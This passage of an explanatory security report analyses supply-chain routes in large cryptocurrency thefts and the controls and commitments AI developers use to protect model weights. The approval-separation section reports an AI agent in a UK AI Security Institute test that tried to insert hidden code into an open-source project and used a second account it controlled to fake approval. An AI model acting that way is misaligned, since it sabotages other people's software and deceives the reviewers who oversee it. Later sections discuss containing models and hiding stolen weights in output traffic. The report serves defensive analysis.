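For poisoned packages, which infect machines before the hackers have chosen a target, *s* is the chance that the hackers notice whose machine they have infected and decide to pursue it.

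### Suppliers that fail together

The formula assumes that suppliers are compromised independently. Cascades break this assumption because one compromise makes another more likely, and shared packages break it because a single malicious release can infect several suppliers on the same day. Whether the formula overestimates or underestimates the risk depends on how the firm arrived at *a*.

If *a* already covers every way into each supplier, including through other suppliers, the formula gives too high a result. In the extreme case, the firm in the first example would lose its assets through all 20 suppliers at once or through none. Its yearly chance of a loss would then be 0.1%, not 2%, with losses concentrated in a few very bad years. However the suppliers are connected, *P* can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, which is 2% here.

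More often, the firm will have judged each supplier by the supplier's own defences and overlooked what the supplier depends on. For example, nobody assessing 3CX in 2022 would have thought to include X_TRADER. When a firm overlooks such dependencies, *a* is too low, and *P* probably is too.

Both errors show up in a small extension of the example. Each of the 20 suppliers still has a 1% yearly chance of a direct compromise, but all of them now use the same package. The package has a 0.5% yearly chance of a malicious release, and each supplier has a 40% chance of installing that release before someone removes it.

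| Calculation | Yearly chance of a loss |
|---|---|
| Ignore the package and treat the suppliers as independent | 1.98% |
| Include the package, and allow for its reaching many suppliers at once | 2.25% |
| Include the package in each supplier's *a*, but still treat them as independent | 2.37% |

Ignoring the package causes the larger error here, and it makes the firm look safer than it is. The yearly figures also don't show how bad the rare year with a malicious release would be. The hackers would have a foothold at about eight of the 20 suppliers, and the firm's chance of a loss that year would be 56%. That is probably too high for a real attack, because hackers with thousands of new victims can't pursue each one as closely. But a firm that plans for one compromised supplier at a time would be unprepared for eight at once.

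### Did a supplier let the hackers into KelpDAO?

KelpDAO ran a bridge, which lets people use a token on more than one blockchain by locking tokens on one while matching ones circulate on another. KelpDAO's contract on Ethereum required a signed message from a verifier before it released locked tokens. The verifier, a service that checks what has happened on the other blockchain, was run by LayerZero.

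According to LayerZero (2026), on 6 March 2026 the hackers tricked one of its developers into copying a malicious project from GitHub. They stole the developer's session keys, which served the same purpose as the session tokens stolen from Safe's developer. LayerZero required multi-factor login at the time, and its security software didn't detect the malware. From 30 March the hackers used the keys to explore LayerZero's cloud systems.

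They then altered the software on two groups of servers that supplied the verifier with data from the other blockchain. The altered software sent false data to the verifier and correct data to LayerZero's monitoring tools, so the monitoring showed nothing wrong. The verifier also used servers outside the company. On 18 April the hackers flooded those with traffic until LayerZero's system fell back to using only its own servers. About an hour later the verifier signed a forged message, and Kelp's contract released 116,500 tokens, worth about $292 million.

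KelpDAO therefore belongs among the supplier cases. Its contract accepted the message because LayerZero's real verifier had signed it, much as customers' computers accepted the 3CX app, and nobody at Kelp had to approve anything.

Kelp had also increased its own risk by reducing the number of verifiers that had to agree from two to one. This raised *d* in the formula, because compromising LayerZero alone was now enough to release the tokens, whereas before the hackers would have had to deceive both verifiers. The change may also have raised *s*, if the hackers looked for an application that relied on a single verifier.

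LayerZero says in its report's summary that Mandiant and CrowdStrike attribute the theft to TraderTraitor. But in the body of the report, it says both firms have high confidence that North Korea was responsible and only medium confidence that the group was TraderTraitor.

### The largest thefts by first route

Eight thefts of more than $200 million since 2022 have been publicly attributed to North Korea. The table sorts them by where the hackers first got in.

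| Theft | Loss | First route |
|---|---|---|
| Ronin, March 2022 | $620 million | Own staff: a fake job offer to an engineer at the company that built it |
| DMM Bitcoin, May 2024 | $308 million | Supplier: Ginco |
| WazirX, July 2024 | $235 million | Disputed between the exchange and its wallet supplier, Liminal |
| Bybit, February 2025 | $1.5 billion | Supplier: Safe |
| Drift, April 2026 | $285 million | Own staff or systems |
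| KelpDAO, April 2026 | $292 million | Supplier: LayerZero |
| Bitget, September 2026 | $387.5 million | Own systems, possibly a code flaw |
| Binance, October 2026 | $6.34 billion | Own staff |

Some of these entries are more certain than others. The FBI has publicly blamed North Korea for the thefts from Ronin, DMM, Bybit and Binance. The attribution for Bitget comes from the exchange's chief executive, Gracy Chen. She said that hackers had breached a back-end system of its wallet services and exploited vulnerabilities there (Greig, 2026, *Crypto CEO accuses North Korea of stealing $387 million from Bitget platform*). The hackers may have got in through a flaw in Bitget's code, or they may have got in some other way and then exploited the flaw.

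The Drift figure comes from TRM Labs' *North Korea Stole 76% of All Crypto Hack Value in 2026*. Fortune's *Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with 280 million* (2026) gives a slightly lower one. Such differences are normal because the stolen coins' prices change by the hour.

The eight thefts total just under $10 billion, and Bybit and Binance account for 79% of that. Suppliers' share depends heavily on whether those two are included.

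| First route | Number of thefts | Value | Share of value | Share without Binance | Share without Binance or Bybit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | 3 | $2.10 billion | 21% | 58% | 28% |
| Own staff or systems | 4 | $7.63 billion | 77% | 36% | 61% |
| Disputed | 1 | $0.24 billion | 2% | 6% | 11% |

On 28 October 2026, this table would have shown suppliers as the main route by value. Two days later, it would have shown the victims' own staff instead. Neither conclusion would have been very reliable, because each depended on a single theft. Reclassifying the doubtful cases changes the result far less. If the WazirX, Drift and Bitget thefts all turned out to have begun at a supplier, the suppliers' share would rise from 21% to 30%.

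This concentration is typical of cryptocurrency theft. Chainalysis found that three hacks made up more than two thirds of the funds stolen in 2025, according to Fortune's *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto* (2025). TRM Labs found that the Drift and KelpDAO thefts made up 3% of incidents and 76% of the value stolen in the first four months of 2026. A firm that wants to know how often hackers use each route should therefore look at the number of thefts, although three out of eight is a very small sample.

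The categories are also less distinct than they look. At Ginco, Safe and LayerZero, the hackers began by deceiving an employee, as they did with Ronin and Binance. Whether a theft counts as a supplier case depends on which company the deceived employee worked for.

### What the record leaves out

A large theft shows up on a public ledger, but a failed attempt doesn't. If hackers compromise a wallet supplier and give up after a month, the public may never hear of it. The public record therefore understates *a* and overstates *d*.

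The two errors partly cancel out when *a*, *s* and *d* are multiplied, so the number of completed thefts is a better guide to the product than the cases are to each factor. There were three supplier thefts above $200 million in just under five years. If about 50 firms had that much to steal at any time, each had about a 1.2% chance per year of a theft that large. If there were 200 such firms, the chance was about 0.3%. Three thefts are also consistent with a long-run average of anywhere from less than one to almost nine over a period of that length. The 2% in the first example is therefore on the high side, but plausible for one of the most attractive targets.

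Small thefts are missing too. The *DPRK Crypto Threats Report* gives the researcher Taylor Monahan's count of 263 North Korean incidents from 2016 to early 2026, worth $6.75 billion, and notes that mainstream reporting misses hundreds of smaller ones. It attributes 79 incidents in 2025 to North Korea, worth $2.06 billion. Excluding Bybit, those incidents averaged about $7 million each. Few of the victims could have paid for an investigation like the one that traced the Bybit theft back to Safe, so attacks through suppliers could easily have gone unrecognised. According to DL News (2025), the analysis firm Elliptic counts only the thefts it is certain North Korea committed and says the true total may be higher.

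Companies also have reasons to say that the first break-in happened at another company. A victim looks less careless if its supplier failed, and a supplier that admits failure can lose its other customers. The day after the KelpDAO theft, LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Statement* (2026) called the incident "a direct consequence" of Kelp's decision to use one verifier. Three weeks later, according to The Block's *LayerZero issues public apology for Kelp DAO exploit response*, LayerZero apologised and conceded that it should not have let its verifier act alone for high-value transactions. The first statement was accurate about Kelp's settings, but someone who read only that might have classified the theft as the customer's mistake.

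The WazirX dispute never reached that point. Mandiant, working for WazirX, found no evidence that anyone had compromised the three laptops its staff used to sign. The accounting firm Grant Thornton, working for Liminal, found no evidence of a breach there. The two findings can't both be complete, since somebody altered what the signers approved. Each company published the finding that cleared it. The Bybit classification is much more reliable, because Safe's investigators agreed with Bybit's.

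There is even less evidence for AI developers. OpenAI's two exposures to poisoned packages in 2026 suggest that *a* is well above zero for the open-source projects these companies use. There is no public case of anyone stealing a leading developer's model weights through a supplier. Because such a theft could go unnoticed, the absence of known cases is much weaker evidence about *d* for an AI developer than it would be for an exchange.

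## Controls that would have broken each chain

No single control would have stopped all of these attacks. If 3CX had accepted logins only from company computers, the hackers could not have used the password they stole from an employee's home machine. The same rule would not have hindered the Binance hackers, because they were working from a company laptop. *The $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025), by the security firm Trail of Bits, also argues that firms need several overlapping controls.

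In the formula for supplier risk, a supplier's controls reduce *a*, the chance that hackers compromise the supplier. A customer can rarely enforce those controls, so its own controls mostly reduce *d*, the chance that a compromised supplier lets hackers reach the protected asset.

### Logins that work on only one machine

To limit access to managed devices, a company puts a secret key on each computer it issues, preferably in a chip that never releases it. The VPN sends the computer a random number and lets it in only if it returns the number signed with that key. A home computer has no key, so it fails the test even with the right password. The 3CX hackers would have had to find another way in.

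Allowing access only from company computers would not have helped JumpCloud or Binance, whose engineers ran the malware on work computers. The rule also requires a company to buy and maintain a computer for everyone who needs access, including contractors. An open-source project can't do that for its volunteers, so the rule offers no protection against a hijacked maintainer like Jason Saayman of Axios.

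Binding a session to one device extends the same idea past the login. The service ties the session token to a key stored in the computer's chip and regularly requires a fresh signature from that key. The hackers who breached Safe used a developer's tokens from their own machine, which this control would have blocked. They also had malware on the developer's Mac and could have sent their commands through it, but only while the Mac was on, and security software there would have had more chances to detect them.

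At Binance, the hackers took a deployment token from Engineer A's computer and used it from Engineer C's. Binding the token to A's computer would have blocked that, but the hackers controlled both computers and could have used the token from A's instead. The main drawback of binding is compatibility, because every service and command-line tool that a developer uses has to support bound sessions.

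A company can get some of the same benefit from simpler rules. A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), summarises ten controls that Anthropic uses to protect its model weights, and two of them are relevant to the Safe intrusion. Anthropic requires users of privileged cloud accounts to log in again every hour, whereas Safe's tokens probably lasted 12 hours. It also rejects privileged operations from unapproved network locations, which would have blocked the hackers' ExpressVPN addresses. Hourly logins are a nuisance, though, and people who see a prompt eight times a day may start approving it without looking.

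### Keeping releases and signing keys apart from everyday work

*(Not So) Safe{Wallet}*, by the security researcher adnanthekhan, examined Safe's public GitHub settings after the Bybit theft and found that the company did not separate its releases enough from everyday work. Five days after the theft, Safe was still using the same cloud role for development, staging and production releases. There is no evidence that the hackers went through GitHub.

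He recommends a dedicated release role that works only after a second person approves the release. This would have stopped the Bybit theft only if Safe's AWS account had also blocked direct changes to the live page, since the hackers already had a developer's AWS session. It would not have stopped the 3CX hackers, who controlled the build servers and could wait for an approved release. A second approval also slows urgent fixes, and a project with one maintainer has no second person to approve releases.

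Approval from a second account may not come from a second person. In July 2026, during a UK AI Security Institute test with live internet access, an AI agent tried to insert hidden code into an open-source project. According to the blog post on Anthropic's report, the agent used a second account it controlled to make the change look approved. A company can make this harder by requiring each approver to use a hardware key issued to a particular employee.

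adnanthekhan also recommends splitting each release into two jobs. The first downloads packages, builds the program and signs a record of what it did. The second checks the record and publishes the program without running any new code. Only the second job has access to the release credentials. He adds that neither should reuse cached files from earlier builds, because those can bring in code that isn't in the reviewed source.

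If OpenAI had divided its signing job this way, the Axios malware would have had no certificate to steal. The malware could still have altered the app before the second job signed it, so this arrangement protects the key better than it protects the app. The drawbacks are modest, mostly some engineering time and slower releases.

A separate signing job also doesn't help if copies of the key are stored elsewhere. In OpenAI's second exposure, the attackers reached signing certificates through source code repositories. A company can avoid that by keeping the key in a hardware device that signs files without releasing the key, although an intruder with access to the device could still use it to sign files.

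### Records of how a program was built

Code signing shows who issued a program but not how they made it. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), an industry specification, addresses this gap with provenance, a record of the source code and build platform that produced a file. SLSA grades builds from level 0 to level 3.

| Build level | What the producer must provide | What it protects against | Relevant case |
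|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Provenance showing how the program was built | Mistakes | – |
| 2 | Signed provenance from a hosted build platform | Tampering after the build | Axios and Mastra, where hackers published outside the usual automated process |
| 3 | A hardened build platform | Tampering during the build | 3CX |

Provenance protects a customer only if somebody checks it. SLSA suggests that the registry could reject a package that didn't come from the project's official source code, or that the program installing it could reject one from an untrusted builder. Either check would probably have stopped the malicious Axios and Mastra releases. But a company that strictly required provenance would have to give up every package whose maintainers don't produce it.

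SLSA's first two levels would have added little protection for 3CX. The hackers controlled the machines that built the app, so the build record could have correctly identified those machines while omitting what the hackers did on them. SLSA describes its higher levels as making such attacks more difficult, but not as preventing them, and uses SolarWinds as the example.

Reproducible builds offer a stronger test. Two teams compile the same source code on separate machines, remove the signatures and compare the results byte by byte. If an intruder has altered the build on only one machine, the files differ. This could have exposed the altered library in 3CX's app before any customer received the app. The test would have failed if both teams had used the same infected precompiled library, so they need to compile the libraries too.

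Getting identical files takes work, because compilers often insert dates, folder names and other details that vary between machines. Outsiders can repeat the build of an open-source program, but with closed software such as 3CX's, the vendor has to give a second party access to its source code and probably pay for the service.

Neither method would have helped JumpCloud's customers, who were running unaltered software. SLSA can also miss malicious dependencies, because it rates a program separately from the packages inside it. A level 3 program can contain a malicious package and still have an accurate record of how it was built. Customers can apply SLSA to each dependency in turn, but a large program may have a thousand.

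Provenance can also lead back to poisoned source code, as it would for projects hit by PolinRider. Version 1.2 of SLSA added levels for source code, which cover a project's history and the enforcement of its rules. Those levels are relevant because PolinRider's hackers rewrote project histories, but most of the victims were individual developers with little reason to adopt a formal standard.

### Waiting before installing, and the cost of late fixes

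A company can set its computers to refuse any package release less than a day old. A day is often long enough for somebody to find the malware, as the Axios and arrayref cases showed. The rule also has to cover indirect dependencies, because the Axios hackers put their malware in a second package.

A one-day wait would not have protected people who installed 3CX's app or X_TRADER, because the tampering went unnoticed for much longer. Safe's web page and JumpCloud's commands reached customers immediately, without a new version that customers could have delayed installing.

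A waiting period works best when security firms also scan new packages. If everyone waited, fewer people would install a malicious release early enough to raise the alarm. Huntress, for example, detected the Axios attack on its customers' machines. Scanning doesn't depend on victims, and one firm that scans new packages caught arrayref's malicious dependency almost immediately.

The more serious drawback of delaying updates is that some new releases fix flaws that attackers are already exploiting. Suppose a company that installs every release immediately has a 2% yearly chance of a break-in through a malicious one, and that defenders catch 90% of malicious releases within a day and 97% within a week. Suppose also that the company needs ten urgent security fixes a year, and that each day without one carries a 0.05% chance of a break-in.

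| Waiting period | Risk from malicious releases | Risk from late fixes | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 0% | 2% |
| One day | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| One week | 0.06% | 3.5% | About 3.6% |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the best delay may be short. Most of the benefit comes on the first day, while the downside of waiting keeps growing, so with these figures, waiting a week is worse than not waiting at all.

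Exempting urgent fixes from the delay removes much of that drawback but encourages hackers to label malware as an urgent fix. A company should require confirmation of the fix from a source other than the account that published it, such as a security firm or a public vulnerability database. A person can then approve that one version and leave the delay in place for everything else.

In October 2024, Anthropic described plans to pursue both aims by scanning all incoming packages and restricting any device that fell behind on critical updates until it had installed them. Scanning avoids a fixed delay, but it can miss new malware, as VirusTotal did with 3CX's app.

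### Less power for the provider's agent

The surest way to protect a sensitive machine from an agent like JumpCloud's is not to install one. An exchange could keep such agents off its signing computers, and an AI developer could keep them off the computers that administer its model weights. The hackers could then have used JumpCloud to reach ordinary laptops at those firms, but they would have needed another way into the sensitive machines.

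Somebody still has to update the excluded computers by hand, which is manageable for five signing laptops but not for a few thousand engineers' machines. Staff may also forget an excluded machine, leaving it with old software that hackers can exploit.

For everyone else, a list of approved programs would help. JumpCloud's agent ran a script on the four Macs that downloaded a backdoor. A strict list would have blocked the backdoor even with the agent approved. This protection fails if the agent can edit the list, as a program with full control of a computer often can.

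A provider could also design its agent to run only commands signed with a key that the customer holds. The agent would then ignore any command that an intruder inserted into the provider's database. The customer would have to guard another key, however, and could lose control of its devices by losing it. Binance's AI tool needed similar limits, since one employee's access to it apparently also gave access to other people's computers. Limits on agents would not have protected Bybit, whose signers were using a web page.

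### A second view of the transaction

Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* lists four changes Bybit could have made. The firm notes that it inferred some of Bybit's practices from the outside. Some of its proposals fit what investigators later established much better than others.

Two of the proposals, dedicated signing computers and separate infrastructure for them, would protect a firm if hackers infected its own machines. Trail of Bits first believed this had happened at Bybit. These measures would not have been enough there, because a clean computer would have loaded the same altered page from Safe.

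A third proposal addresses that problem. Before approving, each signer uses a small program on a separate computer to calculate the hash of the intended transaction, then compares it with the hash on the hardware wallet's screen. Bybit's hackers sent the wallet a different message from the one on the web page, so the hashes would not have matched.

Whether the check works depends on where the program gets the transaction's details. Safe's server held the routine transfer, so a program that used the server's copy would have revealed the mismatch. If the hackers had also put the altered message on the server, the hashes would have agreed, and the signers would have had to catch the attack by noticing the unfamiliar destination and the delegatecall. The first signer should therefore enter the details from Bybit's own records. Comparing 64 characters takes a minute or two, which is reasonable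 for a cold-wallet transfer but impractical for thousands of daily withdrawals.

The fourth proposal is to disable delegatecall. This would have stopped the theft even if every signer had approved it, but Bybit would have needed another method for token transfers like the one it made in January. Trail of Bits offers a less drastic option, a wallet that ties each signature to one piece of code.

The firm also suggests a time lock, which delays a transaction so that staff can cancel it. The lock would have to delay every kind of instruction, because one that applied only to outgoing payments would not have delayed the hackers' message, which moved no money.

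Rivas and colleagues consider script pinning, in which a page lists the hash of each script it is allowed to run and the browser refuses any other. They conclude that this would have prevented the attack if the hackers had been able to alter Safe's scripts but not the page that listed the hashes. The hackers had access to Safe's storage for the live site, so they could probably have changed both.

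Their suggestion of an internal policy check is more promising, but it matters where the check runs. The hackers sent the transaction to Ethereum themselves, so a service that examined only the transactions Bybit sent would have missed it. Bybit could have made the service a required signer, or had it test each signature as Safe's server received it. The first signature didn't match the routine transfer, so testing signatures on arrival could have raised an alarm while the hackers still needed two more signatures.

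No person approved the thefts at Binance, so a better display would not have helped. Limits inside the signing service might have reduced the losses. If the service had capped signing at $100 million an hour and rejected delegations like the one the hackers used to take the ether, they could have taken at most about $400 million during the theft instead of $6.34 billion. On a busy day, such a cap would make honest customers wait for their money.

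### Limits on what can leave

A company can limit where its computers connect and how much data they send. A limit on destinations would have stopped the Axios attack in a build system, because the malware's installation script had to fetch the backdoor from the hackers' server. A build job usually needs to reach only a package registry and a few other services, so the company can block everything else.

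The same limit would have been less effective against the malware in 3CX's app and X_TRADER, which contacted GitHub and Trading Technologies' website. On engineers' laptops, a strict list of allowed destinations would also interfere with ordinary research and testing.

Limiting the volume of outbound data does almost nothing to protect a key holder, because signatures are tiny, but it is much more useful for protecting model weights. At one megabit per second, two terabytes would take about 185 days to transfer out. Anthropic announced limits of this kind in May 2025 as part of its ASL-3 protections, a higher level of safeguards.

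A working model has to send answers to its users, and a thief could hide stolen data in them. If a service produces a million tokens (pieces of words) a second, at four bytes each, it sends 32 megabits per second of legitimate traffic. A thief who hid data in a tenth of that traffic could copy two terabytes in about 58 days. The company also needs exceptions when it moves weights between data centres, and hackers will look for those.

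Complete isolation would close more attack routes but disrupt work much more. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company cut risky research workloads off from the internet, mainly to contain its own models after an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The same barriers would obstruct malware from a poisoned package. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research", and many workloads were still on hold when it published the account in August.

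In May 2026, Anthropic was sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years, according to its *Previous goals*. By October, it had built prototypes to measure how much isolation would slow its work, and it planned to start running some models for users in isolated environments soon. The prototypes did not include matching physical security.

### What AI developers have promised about suppliers

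The usual standard for protecting model weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by RAND, an American research institute. It lists 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories, one of which is supply-chain attacks. It also defines five security levels by the attacker each should withstand. SL3 is meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders, SL4 the standard operations of leading state hacking agencies, and SL5 the top agencies' highest-priority operations. RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

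The North Korean attacks seem to fall around SL3 and SL4. A state runs the groups and can let them work on one target for months. But most of their methods are also available to criminals, as TeamPCP showed when it poisoned LiteLLM. An AI developer that reached SL3 in practice would already have blocked many of these methods.

The safety and security chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI requires each signatory to say which attackers its security should stop, including at least insiders and non-state outsiders. The code doesn't set a RAND level. The chapter also calls for background checks on employees and contractors who could get access to unreleased weights. This covers people at outside firms more clearly than it covers software from those firms.

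Of the three developers, Anthropic has published the most specific terms for suppliers. In July 2026, it wrote on its Transparency Hub that all suppliers must follow a code of conduct and apply equivalent standards to their own suppliers. Vendors that hold Anthropic's data or host its infrastructure must also have a documented security programme, independent audits and recognised certifications.

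These terms suit a cloud provider or a company that prepares training data, but they fit less well in the cases where a supplier's software did the damage. A maker of phone software might hold none of Anthropic's data, so the stricter terms might not apply to it, and the topics listed in the code of conduct don't include how a supplier builds its software. Volunteers like Saayman sign no contract. Anthropic's 2024 plans addressed more of these gaps by requiring provenance for packages and mentioning SLSA, but the company called its descriptions of those plans non-binding.

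Anthropic also says which attackers it doesn't claim to stop. Its May 2025 report described the ASL-3 measures as protecting weights from non-state attackers. That month, it also excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state from the threats covered by the ASL-3 security standard. According to the blog post's summary, the August 2026 risk report excludes state attackers who use chains of previously unknown flaws. Anthropic said no leading developer could reliably stop them.

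The known North Korean attacks on key holders relied mostly on deception and stolen credentials, not on unknown flaws, so the 2026 exclusion would not cover most of them. The broader 2025 description would cover them because a state was responsible. Anthropic has recommended more for the whole industry than it promises to do alone. thezvi points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's current policy names RAND's SL4 in those recommendations.

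OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes a security programme aligned with ISO 27001, an international standard that includes controls for supplier relationships. The programme protects unreleased weights with encryption, multi-factor login, approval by several people and detailed logs. Its overview groups risks into network, device and personnel, and doesn't rank the attackers the programme should withstand.

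Anthropic has also set requirements that outside firms testing its models must meet before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. OpenAI promised to give its testing partners recommended security controls, which sounds less strict.

Google DeepMind ties its security more directly to RAND's scale. Its *Frontier Safety Framework*, revised in September 2025, recommends a level for each dangerous capability, rising to SL4 for models that could automate AI research. SL4 covers state attackers, and a developer must address supply-chain attacks to meet it. But the framework recommends these levels for the whole field, so they don't show how Google's models are protected today.

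### What outsiders can check

Customers can check an app's signature and see whether a package comes with provenance, but they can't inspect the controls around model weights, which operate entirely inside the developer's organization.

For those, outsiders depend on auditors and on the developer's own reports. OpenAI cites SOC 2 Type II evaluations, in which an outside auditor tests whether a company's controls worked over a period of time. Anthropic makes its compliance documents available through its Trust Center website. These audits are useful evidence that a control exists, but they seldom recreate a months-long attack through a supplier. Anthropic's 2024 plans included hiring outside experts to simulate supply-chain compromises, which would be a more relevant test if the company published the results.

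Companies can reasonably disclose only so much about their security, because a list of weaknesses would help attackers. Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten weight controls and did not identify which six. It also aims to achieve "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 2027, but the public version of its plan omits some details. Outsiders will find it hard to judge whether the company has met that target.

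When it endorsed California's SB 53, Anthropic said the bill would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days and penalize them for breaking commitments in their published frameworks. Anthropic has a separate framework for complying with that law, but its supplier terms appear on a page about voluntary commitments. A promise about suppliers is easier to enforce if the developer puts it in the compliance framework.

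One of Anthropic's disclosures shows how long a missing control can go unnoticed. From May 2025 to April 2026, the company ran all traffic from its human-feedback vendors without the filters that block dangerous biological requests. About 50,000 people had this access, and only the vendors had vetted them. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have caught. Outsiders learned of the gap only because Anthropic reported it in a blog post, which says the company later reviewed the conversations it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse.
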